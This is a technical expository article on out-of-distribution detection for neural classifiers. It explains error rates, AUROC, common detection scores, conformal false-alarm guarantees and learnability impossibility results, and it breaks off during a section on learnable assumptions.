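# Out-of-distribution detection with provable guarantees: what has been proved and under which assumptions

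## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what a guarantee about it says

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that produced a model's training data. A classifier needs this check because it can only output the classes it has learned. If a user mistakenly uploads a chest X-ray to a network trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses, the network may label it "dog", quite possibly with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. An out-of-distribution detector works alongside the classifier and flags the X-ray, so that a person can look at it or the system can withhold a prediction.

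The photographs in this example are in-distribution (ID) inputs, or inliers, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The X-ray is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier. Outliers come from a different distribution, usually one with classes absent from training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) formalize the detection task in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from the ID distribution. The test inputs are a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and the share that is OOD, called the contamination rate, is unknown. The learner must assign the ID inputs to their correct classes and mark the rest as OOD, without having to classify the outliers further.

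Nearly every detector consists of a score and a threshold. The detection score is a number computed for each input, and here a higher score means the input is more like the training data. The detector accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and flags the rest. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) take the probability density of the ID data as the ideal score. The ideal detector then accepts a density level set, which is the region where that density is above a chosen value. Nobody knows this density for data such as animal photographs, so practical scores are substitutes for it.

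### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 animal photographs and 200 X-rays through a detector and sorts the images into three bands by score. The counts are invented.

| Score band | Photographs (ID) | X-rays (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 20 |
| Middle | 250 | 40 |
| Low | 50 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

With the threshold between the low and middle bands, the detector flags 50 of the 1,000 photographs, a false-alarm rate of 5%. It accepts 60 of the 200 X-rays, a miss rate of 30%. This threshold accepts 95% of the photographs, so 30% is also the detector's FPR95, the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Moving the threshold up to the boundary between the middle and high bands cuts the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-alarm rate to 30%.

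The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half, so it needs no threshold. In the table, a photograph in the high band outscores 90% of the X-rays and ties with the other 10%, which counts as 0.95. The values for the middle and low bands are 0.80 and 0.35. Weighting by the share of photographs in each band gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.35, or about 0.88. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but an operator has to run the detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different miss rates at their chosen thresholds.

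Unlike these figures, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common X-rays are in use. In the test, 140 of the 190 alarms were X-rays, or 74%. If only 10 X-rays arrive with every 1,000 photographs, the same error rates produce 50 false alarms and 7 correct ones, so only 12% of alarms are X-rays.

The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in two literatures. Machine-learning papers on OOD detection usually treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts. "FPR95" and the error rate that Morteza and Li define both use this meaning. Statisticians treat outliers as the positive class, so their false positive is an inlier that the detector flags. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the term this way, and so does *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), although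 it is a machine-learning paper. Its "strict control of false positive rates" applies to the 5% in the example above, not to the 30%. The quickest way to tell which error a claimed rate measures is to check whether its denominator is the number of ID inputs or the number of OOD inputs.

### Four common scores

A neural classifier turns an input into a vector of features in its last hidden layer, then turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities. The four common scores use values from different stages of this calculation.

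The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the class probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". The baseline's AUROC was 95% with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as ID data and pictures of scenes as outliers. It was 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, which are much closer to the training data.

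The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, $\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$, where $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$. It keeps information about the overall size of the logits, which the softmax divides away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number whose maximum softmax probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99. Their energy scores, 11.19 and 7.11, are much easier to tell apart. (Energy itself has the opposite sign, so papers often write this score as "negative energy".)

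The Mahalanobis score uses the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is

$$\max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $f(x)$ now stands for the feature vector. This is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction rescaled by how much the training features vary along it. Lee and colleagues report the "TNR at TPR 95%", which is one minus the FPR95.

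The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from the input's feature vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training examples, after rescaling every vector to length one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) proposed it to avoid assuming a particular shape for the feature distribution. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$.

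### Why only one of the two error rates can be measured in advance

A team about to deploy the animal classifier can hold out 2,000 photographs and measure the fraction the detector flags. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the fraction flagged will usually be within one percentage point of it. The result applies in deployment as long as future photographs come from the same source.

The miss rate has no such test, because "out of distribution" covers every other kind of input, including X-rays, screenshots, drawings and photographs of zebras. The team can collect X-rays and measure the miss rate on them, but that number need not hold for anything else. Morteza and Li tested GEM, a score built on a Gaussian model of the features, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs, so the false-alarm rate was 5% whatever the outliers were. The detector missed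 13.42% of the outliers when these were house numbers and 68.03% when they were scenes from the Places365 collection.

Any detector that accepts some inputs has a worst-case miss rate of 100%, because some distribution of outliers lies entirely inside the region it accepts. Any bound below 100% therefore requires either an assumption about the outliers or data that contain some of them. According to the impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues, assuming that no outlier is identical to an ID input is not enough in general. Bomatter and colleagues note that in practice, ID data are enough to set a tolerable false-alarm rate, but choosing the best trade-off between false alarms and misses would also require known outliers.

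Even a useless detector can satisfy a bound on false alarms. A detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of everything at random has a false-alarm rate of 5% and misses 95% of outliers. Showing that the score separates outliers from inliers therefore requires separate evidence.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee specifies which error it bounds, over what randomness the bound holds, what it assumes about the ID and OOD data, and what data the detector needs. A complete guarantee for the animal classifier could assume that the calibration photographs, which are ID examples held out from training and used to set the threshold, are drawn independently from the source that will supply future photographs. It could then state that, with probability at least 99% over that draw, the detector will flag at most 5% of future photographs from that source, whatever the outliers look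 like. This guarantee does not bound how many X-rays the detector will fail to flag.

Many theorems bound something other than an error rate, such as an average score or the classifier's confidence. Bounding the error rate then requires a further argument. For example, the average score of X-rays can be far below that of photographs while one X-ray in ten still scores above the threshold.

Readers most easily overlook what a guarantee treats as random. Bates and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. A marginal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so it describes the average across many teams that each drew their own set. One team with an unlucky set may see too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. A calibration-conditional guarantee holds for at least a chosen fraction of teams, say 99%, but makes the detector somewhat less able to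 catch outliers.

The weakest common assumption about the ID data is that calibration inputs and future ID inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but the assumption may fail when future photographs come from a new camera. Stronger assumptions specify the shape of the distribution, for example that the features of each class are Gaussian, and a user can test these. Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on their network's features, and it rejected the Gaussian shape for each class at the 5% level.

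Guarantees differ in what they assume about OOD data, from nothing at all to a fully specified distribution. Guarantees on false alarms need no such assumption because the false-alarm rate depends only on ID data. Some guarantees on misses require outliers to lie at least a minimum distance from the support of the ID data, the smallest closed region that contains all its probability. Others require future outliers to come from the same distribution as outliers already collected. These need data beyond the ID set, either an unlabelled collection that includes some outliers or an auxiliary set of known outliers. In many applications, this data requirement alone determines whether the guarantee can be used.

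### The order in which the guarantees appeared

Guarantees for outlier detectors existed before Morteza and Li's paper. Bates and colleagues trace their guarantees to the tolerance regions of the statisticians Wilks, Wald and Tukey, which contain a specified share of a population with a specified level of confidence.

In machine learning, *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) bounded the miss rate itself. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard form of guarantee in learning theory.) The motivating case was a classifier of freshwater insects that meets species absent from its training set. Given clean examples, an unlabelled set with some outliers in it, and an upper limit on the contamination rate, the algorithm finds a threshold that catches, say, 95% of the outliers. The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor,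 but there are then more false alarms. The theorem also requires far more data when outliers are rare, since halving the contamination rate roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

Meinke and Hein (*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, 2019; conference version 2020) modified a classifier so that, far from the training data, it provably gives each of its $M$ classes a probability of at most slightly more than $1/M$. They also bounded its confidence on every input within a given distance of a chosen point. The only earlier guarantee they knew of was in the 2018 paper. In April 2021, Bates and colleagues gave false-alarm guarantees that hold for any score. These use conformal p-values, which rank a new input's score among the calibration scores.

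Morteza and Li posted their paper in December 2021 and published it in 2022. They wrote that there was "limited prior work providing provable guarantees", which understates the earlier work on guarantees in general, and they cited none of the three papers just described. They analyzed three scores that practitioners were already using, the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis score and the energy score. Modeling the data as a mixture of Gaussians, they showed that each score can differ from the true density. They then derived GEM, which matches the density in that model, and related its average values to the distance between outliers and ID classes and to the number of classes. These results help explain when detection becomes harder, but they do not bound the miss rate.

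The learnability theory of OOD detection began with a 2022 conference paper by Fang and colleagues, which they extended in 2024. They call OOD detection learnable when some algorithm, given only ID samples, gets close to the lowest possible error on every pair of ID and OOD distributions that the assumptions allow.

| Work | What it bounds | Randomness | Assumed of ID data | Assumed of OOD data | Data needed |
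|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2018 | Miss rate | High probability over both training sets | Independent draws | Same distribution in training mixture and in use | Clean ID set, unlabelled mixed set, limit on contamination rate |
| Meinke and Hein | Classifier's confidence | None: covers every input in a stated region | None for the bound itself | None for the bound itself | ID set and auxiliary outliers, for training |
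| Bates and colleagues | False-alarm rate | Average over calibration sets, or high probability over them | Independent draws | None | ID training and calibration sets |
| Morteza and Li | Average scores | Average over ID and OOD inputs | Gaussian classes with shared covariance | One Gaussian with the same covariance | Labelled ID set |
| Fang and colleagues | Excess error or shortfall in AUROC | Average over training sets | Varies by theorem | Varies by theorem | Labelled ID set |

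Later work has relaxed some of the negative results and proved new kinds of bounds. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" and let the required number of samples depend on the distribution, instead of requiring one number that suffices for all distributions. Several cases that were unlearnable under the stricter definition become learnable under this one. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, prove bounds on the AUROC for models that compare an image with stored reference vectors for the known classes. They also show that adding reference vectors never lowers an image's score, so adding them at a fixed threshold cannot lower the miss rate.

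## Finding out whether the miss rate can be bounded at all

Learning theorists have studied how strong an assumption about outliers is needed to bound the miss rate of a detector trained only on ID data, and their main results so far are negative. These results help in judging claimed guarantees, because a guarantee that seems to contradict one of the theorems must either rely on a further assumption or bound something other than the miss rate.

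### What "learnable" means

Fang and colleagues start from a domain space, which is a set of allowed pairs of one ID distribution and one OOD distribution. The learning algorithm can be designed using everything known about the domain space, but not which pair generates the data. It selects a detector from a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, such as the set of all detectors that one network architecture can produce. A detector $h$ assigns each input either one of the $K$ ID classes or an extra label for "OOD".

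A loss function assigns zero to a correct label and a positive number to a wrong one. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the average loss on ID inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ the average loss on outliers. At contamination rate $\alpha$, the risk of the detector is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

With a single ID class and a loss of 1 for every error, $R^{\text{in}}$ is the false-alarm rate and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the miss rate. The examples below all use this case. If one input in ten is an outlier, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate has a risk of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075.

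OOD detection is learnable for a given domain space and hypothesis space if there is an algorithm $A$ and a sequence $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero such that, for every allowed pair and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n).$$

Here $S$ is a set of $n$ labelled ID examples, $A(S)$ is the detector the algorithm returns, and the infimum is the lowest risk detectors in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach or approach. Fang and colleagues call this version strong learnability. Their basic definition considers only the contamination rate that comes with each pair, but the two definitions agree whenever the domain space leaves that rate unrestricted. By Markov's inequality, the bound on the average also implies that the probability of the excess risk being at least 0.1 is at most $\epsilon(n)/0.1$.

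The definition compares a detector with the best one in $\mathcal{H}$, so learnability does not imply a low miss rate. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only one detector and it is useless, detection is still learnable, because that detector is also the best one available. A proof that detection is not learnable shows that some excess risk, which may be large or small, remains on some allowed pair however many ID examples the algorithm receives.

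### The linear condition

For a given allowed pair, let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be the expected ID and OOD risks of the detector that the algorithm returns after $n$ examples. All the examples come from the ID distribution, so neither risk depends on $\alpha$. The expected mixed risk is therefore $(1-\alpha)a_n + \alpha b_n$, which is linear in $\alpha$.

If detection is learnable, these lines must approach the best possible risk at every $\alpha$ as $n$ grows. A limit of straight lines is itself a straight line, so the best possible risk must satisfy

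$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. The left side is never smaller than the right, because no detector can beat the best risk on either kind of input. They prove that the two sides are equal exactly when, for any tolerance, some single detector comes within that tolerance of both the best ID risk and the best OOD risk. When no such detector exists, the right compromise between false alarms and misses depends on the contamination rate, which can't be estimated from ID examples.

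The condition came from an experiment. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues applied the energy score to artificial data with 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 training examples and plotted the risk against $\alpha$. When the ID and OOD data overlapped, the best possible risk followed a bent line, which the detector's straight lines could not match. When a gap separated the ID and OOD data, the best possible risk also followed a straight line.

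For a domain space built from one fixed pair, the linear condition is necessary and sufficient. This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the algorithm in the proof ignores its training data and returns detectors chosen in advance for that pair. When many pairs are allowed, the condition is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

### The smallest counterexample

Suppose only one input is possible, so the ID and OOD distributions both always produce it. A detector can either accept the input, which misses every outlier and gives a risk of $\alpha$, or flag it, which raises a false alarm on every inlier and gives a risk of $1-\alpha$. The left side of the linear condition is therefore $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$. The right side is 0, because one detector has no false alarms and the other has no misses.

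If the algorithm flags the input with probability $q$, its excess risk is $q$ when almost no inputs are outliers and $1-q$ when almost all are. One of these is at least 1/2, however many ID examples the algorithm has seen.

Fang and colleagues turn this example into their first impossibility theorem (Theorem 4 in the 2024 paper). The theorem shows that if every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is unlearnable for any hypothesis space in which two detectors disagree about whether some input is OOD. The proof places both distributions on that input, so the rest of the hypothesis space does not matter.

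### Overlapping distributions

Ruling out identical distributions does not remove the problem, because different distributions can still overlap. Two distributions overlap when both give positive probability density to the same non-negligible region. In the animal example, a photograph of a horse beside a zebra could come from the source of horse pictures or a source of zebra pictures.

Theorem 18 covers detectors with one ID class that are fully connected networks or that threshold a network's softmax or energy score. Detection is unlearnable for them if the two distributions in even one allowed pair overlap. The hypothesis space includes a detector that accepts every input, and so has no false alarms, and another that flags every input, and so has no misses. The right side of the linear condition is therefore 0. Where the distributions overlap, any decision is wrong for some inputs, so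 the left side is above 0.

The theorem does not quantify how much risk the overlap adds. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and outliers evenly between 0.9 and 1.9. Each distribution then has 10% of its probability in the overlap. Any detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 10%, while the best risk falls to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 0 or 1. An algorithm that must handle every $\alpha$ therefore has a worst-case excess risk of at least 0.05, which it can achieve by flagging half of the overlap. Detection is unlearnable in this example, even though a detector with 5% false alarms and 5% misses would satisfy many users.

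The proof relies on the restriction to one ID class. With several overlapping ID classes, even the best detector misclassifies some ID inputs, so the best ID risk is above zero. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some special cases of this kind, even when ID and OOD data overlap. If the hypothesis space can separate the ID classes perfectly, the negative result still holds, because an earlier lemma in the paper requires only that the best ID risk and the best OOD risk are both zero.

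### Disjoint supports and a limited set of detectors

A natural next assumption is that the supports of the ID and OOD distributions are disjoint. A detector that accepts exactly the points in the ID support is then perfect in principle, but it may not belong to $\mathcal{H}$.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a set of detectors is. It is the size of the largest group of inputs for which every possible split into accepted and flagged inputs is produced by some detector in the set. Detectors that each accept one interval of the number line have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither, but given three points, no interval can contain the outer two without the middle one. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is what makes a class of binary classifiers learnable.

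Finite VC dimension makes ordinary binary classification learnable, but in Theorem 5 Fang and colleagues use it to prove that OOD detection is unlearnable when the domain space contains all pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions with disjoint supports. They also assume that for each input some detector in the class flags it, and that there is no finite limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.

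The interval detectors show why. Let ID inputs be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let every outlier be 2. Accepting everything from 1 to 3 gives a risk of $\alpha$, and accepting only 1 gives a risk of $(1-\alpha)/2$. No interval has a lower risk than the smaller of these, which is 1/3 when $\alpha = 1/3$. But one interval has no false alarms and another has no misses, so the linear condition would require the best risk to be 0. The general proof also builds an ID and an OOD distribution, using a pattern of accepting and flagging that the class can't produce. A class of finite VC dimension always lacks some such pattern on a large enough set of points.

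Neural networks of a fixed size with common activation functions have finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to them when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Positive results exist when that number is finite or the allowed distributions meet stronger conditions, which the next section covers.

### What changes with the AUROC

The AUROC compares ID inputs with outliers, so its definition doesn't depend on the contamination rate. The algorithm now returns a score, and its AUROC must approach the best that any score in a given class can reach. In the one-input counterexample, every score has an AUROC of 0.5, so every score is already optimal and the counterexample no longer poses a difficulty.

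A conflict between two kinds of outlier that may accompany the same ID data takes its place. Suppose ID inputs are $x$ or $x'$ with equal probability. If all outliers are $x$, the best score ranks $x'$ higher and reaches an AUROC of 0.75. If all outliers are $x'$, the best score ranks $x$ higher and has the same AUROC. Any one score's AUROCs in the two cases add up to 1, so it falls at least 0.25 short of the best in one of them. ID examples can't show which case holds, because they look the same in both.

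Fang and colleagues express this conflict as a second linear condition. For a fixed ID distribution, the best AUROC against a mixture of two OOD distributions must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The example violates this condition. An even mixture of the two kinds of outlier is identical to the ID data, so the best AUROC against it is 0.5, but the average of the best AUROCs against each kind is 0.75.

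The impossibility theorems for AUROC closely follow the earlier ones. When all pairs are allowed, detection is unlearnable if two scores in the class rank any two inputs in opposite orders (Theorem 6). Theorem 7 covers disjoint supports, for classes in which any input can receive the lowest score. The flexibility of the class is measured by the VC dimension $d$ of the comparisons "does this input score higher than that one?". If $d$ is finite and there are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs, detection is unlearnable. For $d = 10$, about 1,500 inputs are enough. Reporting the AUROC instead of error rates therefore avoids the unknown contamination rate but still requires an assumption about outliers.

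### Disjoint supports are not enough for any set of detectors

Theorem 5 leaves open whether detection could become learnable with a richer hypothesis space, which would always contain the perfect detector, or with an algorithm that can collect more data when the ID distribution is complicated. Garov and Chaudhuri allow both. The detector may accept any subset of the input space, and the algorithm may keep drawing ID examples until its stopping rule is met, as long as it stops with probability 1. They call detection "non-uniformly learnable" if some such algorithm reaches any desired accuracy with any desired confidence below 100%. The algorithm may also know $\alpha$, but this doesn't affect learnability when perfect detectors exist.

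Detection provably remains unlearnable over all pairs of inlier and outlier distributions with disjoint supports. Every algorithm has an expected risk of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on some such pair, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are outliers. The bound is 0.25 when half the inputs are outliers and 0.09 when one in ten is. In the second case, accepting every input has a risk of 0.10.

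The argument needs only the number line, and a slightly simplified version goes as follows.

1. Let ID inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let every outlier be 2. The algorithm must stop on this pair, so some number of examples, say 1,000, is almost always enough for it.
2. Choose a point $y$ between 0 and 1. Cut a gap one millionth wide around $y$ out of the ID distribution, and let every outlier be $y$. The supports are still disjoint.
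3. The chance that any of 1,000 uniform draws lands in the gap is at most 0.001, so the algorithm returns nearly the same detector with or without the gap.
4. Let $\lambda$ be the algorithm's highest expected risk over all these pairs. If it accepts $y$ with probability $p$, its risk on the pair with the gap is at least about $\alpha p$. Hence $p$ is at most about $\lambda/\alpha$, and this holds for nearly every $y$.
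5. On the pair without a gap, the detector therefore accepts at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ of ID inputs on average. Its risk there is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$, which cannot exceed $\lambda$. Rearranging gives $\lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$.

The approximations become exact as the gap shrinks. Collecting more data before stopping does not help, because however many examples the algorithm settles on, it will fail if the gap is small enough.

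The same construction applies to error rates. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to accept, on average, at least 95% of ID inputs. On uniform data, it then accepts a random point between 0 and 1 with probability at least 95%. So for some $y$, it misses outliers in the gap at least about 95% of the time. A detector that flags 5% of its inputs at random has the same miss rate. ID data and the assumption of disjoint supports therefore give no better worst-case bound on misses than random flagging does.

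#### The refuted conjecture

The construction also settles a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that OOD detection is learnable for any hypothesis space that is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense and meets their "compatibility condition". For each ID distribution, this condition requires a single detector that comes as close as desired to the best ID risk and to the best OOD risk for every OOD distribution that may accompany that ID distribution.

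Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses the class of detectors that accept all numbers from 0 to 1 except one. No detector flags two points of the interval, so the class has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn from labeled data. For each pair in the list above, the class contains a perfect detector, which flags only $y$, but no algorithm can reliably find $y$ from ID data.

The example in their appendix has two small flaws. It assigns a small ID probability to the number 3, which every detector in the class flags, so these detectors are not quite perfect. It also allows outliers anywhere in a gap, but a detector in the class can flag only one point there. This satisfies the paper's restatement of the conjecture, which requires a good detector for each pair separately, but not the original compatibility condition. Removing the probability at 3, placing the first pair's outlier at 2 and allowing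 outliers only at the midpoint of each gap fixes both flaws. The proof still works after these changes, so the conjecture is false.

#### Impossibility under stronger assumptions

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem for algorithms that must use one sample size for all pairs. Suppose an algorithm receives $N$ ID examples from a set of $3N$ points, of which $2N$ are ID and $N$ are OOD. Even if all the examples differ, half of the remaining $2N$ points are ID and half are OOD, and the algorithm cannot tell which are which. Accepting them all misses every OOD point, and flagging them all rejects half of the ID points. If the domain space allows such arrangements for every $N$, the worst-case expected risk is at least $\min(\alpha, (1-\alpha)/2)$.

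This theorem and variants of the gap argument show what remains impossible after further assumptions join disjoint supports.

| Added assumption | What remains impossible |
|---|---|
| Outliers lie more than a known distance from the ID support | One sample size for all pairs, if ID data may spread without limit |
| The ID density, or the OOD density, changes at a limited rate (Hölder continuity with known constants) | One sample size for all pairs, if ID data may spread without limit |
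| The ID support is convex, in two or more dimensions | Learning with any sample size, even one that depends on the distribution |
| The ID support is convex and the ID distribution has a density, in two or more dimensions | One sample size for all pairs, even if the ID support has limited size |

Convexity is of limited help because nearly all the ID probability may lie on the boundary. If it lies on a circle, for example, the convex hull of a finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points, so a new ID input will almost always fall outside the hull.

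### Applying the theorems to a real detector

All these results concern the worst pair in a large set, and the proofs choose that pair based on the algorithm. The theorems therefore do not imply that a given detector will fail on a given dataset, and a low miss rate measured on one set of outliers does not contradict them. With a camera trap or a hospital scanner, no adversary places the outliers in a gap one millionth wide. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that benchmark tests have no such adversary either, and suggest that a theory of average risk over plausible pairs might give more positive results, but their paper does not develop one.

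The importance of the overlap results depends on the application. Fang and colleagues suggest that overlap may occur in some near-OOD tasks, where outliers resemble the training data in content or style, such as distinguishing CIFAR-10 from the related collection CIFAR-100. They say that a theory of when such tasks are feasible is an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri question whether detection makes sense in the overlap. If both distributions could have produced an input, there is no definite correct answer even for someone who knows both, and letting the classifier label the input may be harmless if it lies far from any class boundary.

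Disjoint supports are more plausible for raw images than for the features that many scores use. A network can map an X-ray and a photograph of a dog to the same feature vector, and a detector that uses only features cannot tell them apart. For such a detector, any separation assumption has to hold for the features.

The theorems are most useful against broad claims. Suppose a supplier says that its detector trains only on normal data, raises false alarms on at most 5% of normal inputs and misses at most 10% of anything abnormal. If "abnormal" means only that the input lies outside the support of the normal data, no algorithm can meet both limits for all distributions. The supplier could still have a valid guarantee under a narrower assumption, such as a minimum distance between normal and abnormal inputs within a region of known size. It could also have used data that the theorems exclude,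 such as known outliers or unlabelled inputs from deployment. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a batch of unlabelled test inputs could help to estimate the contamination rate, though calibration without labels has its own impossibility result (see the section on drift). A buyer should ask which assumption or extra data supports the 10% limit, and whether it holds for the inputs that the detector will receive.

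## Choosing an assumption under which a detector can be learned

Disjoint supports alone do not bound the miss rate, so a detector trained only on ID data needs a further assumption. Most assumptions with positive results still concern the supports, and *GradPCA* (2025) gives a reason. When a detector compares how likely an input is under the ID and outlier distributions, the best detector depends on the outliers, but if the supports are disjoint, accepting exactly the ID support is best whatever the outliers are.

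### A procedure that never misses an outlier

Garov and Chaudhuri derive their learning algorithms from one general procedure. Take every allowed pair of distributions whose ID support contains the whole training sample $S$, and accept an input only if it lies outside the OOD support in all of these pairs:

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{(D_{\text{in}},\,D_{\text{out}})\,:\; S \subseteq \operatorname{supp} D_{\text{in}}} \big(\operatorname{supp} D_{\text{out}}\big)^{c},$$

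where $c$ marks the complement of a set. The true pair is among those considered, so the miss rate is zero as long as the assumption holds. Only false alarms remain, and a team can measure those on held-out ID examples. If the assumption is too weak, there will be a great many of them. Under disjoint supports alone, any input absent from the sample could be an outlier, and the procedure accepts nothing but the training examples themselves.

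Learning theorists know a close relative of this procedure as the closure rule, which learns a region from examples inside it. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, note that OOD detection with one ID class is a problem of this kind. The assumption is then that some region in a given class contains all ID inputs and no outliers. The rule accepts the intersection of all regions in the class that contain the sample. They restate the classical result that one sample size can suffice for all distributions exactly when the finite intersections of regions in the class have finite VC dimension. The one-sided guarantee already appears in Leslie Valiant's original model of learning, where, as *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) describes it, the learner may leave out a small share of the target region but may not include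 anything outside it.

Suppose each of ten features has a normal range, and every outlier has at least one feature outside its range. The allowed regions are boxes, and the closure rule accepts the smallest box around the sample. A new ID input falls outside this box only if it sets a new minimum or maximum for some feature. Among $m+1$ exchangeable inputs, at most 20 can do so, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most $20/(m+1)$. With 399 examples, this bound is 5%, and the rule misses no outliers.

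Half-planes are much harder to learn this way than boxes, although they look simpler because each is bounded by a single straight line. Their intersections can be polygons with any number of sides. The class of these polygons has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size is enough.

Some of this literature also requires the learner to return a region from the allowed class. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) constructs a class for which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a deterministic learner that meets this requirement exists. An OOD detector may accept a region of any shape, so this result does not limit it.

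### Fixing the sample size in advance or letting it depend on the data

Garov and Chaudhuri call detection uniformly learnable if a number of examples $N(\epsilon, \delta)$, fixed in advance, is enough for every allowed pair to bring the detector's risk within $\epsilon$ of the best possible with probability at least $1-\delta$. Non-uniform learnability, described earlier, doesn't fix this number in advance. A team with a fixed budget for data collection needs uniform learnability, but non-uniform learnability may be enough for a team that can keep collecting data.

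Suppose ID inputs fall into small, widely separated clusters, and outliers fall into other clusters. If there are 100 equally likely ID clusters, 1,000 examples will almost certainly cover nearly all of them. If there are 10,000, the same sample covers at most a tenth, and a detector that must never miss an outlier has to flag all ID inputs from the other clusters, which are at least 90% of ID inputs. No sample size is enough for every possible number of clusters. In each case, though, we can use held-out ID examples to check whether the sample was large enough.

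The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's main results. Every row assumes disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distribution? | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Gap larger than a known $\tau$ | Yes, with balls around the examples | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Smooth ID density or smooth OOD density, with known constants | Yes, with small cells, by occupancy or by count | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
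| Convex ID support, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex ID support and an ID density, two or more dimensions | Yes, with the convex hull | No, even if the ID support has limited size |

The limit on diameter is the easiest of these assumptions to satisfy. Pixel values have a fixed range, and feature vectors rescaled to length one are never more than 2 apart. When no limit is known, the algorithm can estimate one. Garov and Chaudhuri do this by drawing a ball around the first example, just large enough to reach the farthest of the next $(2/\epsilon)\ln(2/\delta)$ examples. For $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 212 examples, and with probability at least 99.5% the ball holds at least 97.5% of the ID probability. Its radius then determines how many more examples the algorithm needs.

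### A gap between ID data and outliers

Under the gap assumption, every point of the ID support is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every point of the OOD support, so no outlier lies within $\tau$ of a training example. The learner accepts every input within $\tau$ of at least one training example. The accepted region is a union of balls centered on the training examples, and it contains no outliers.

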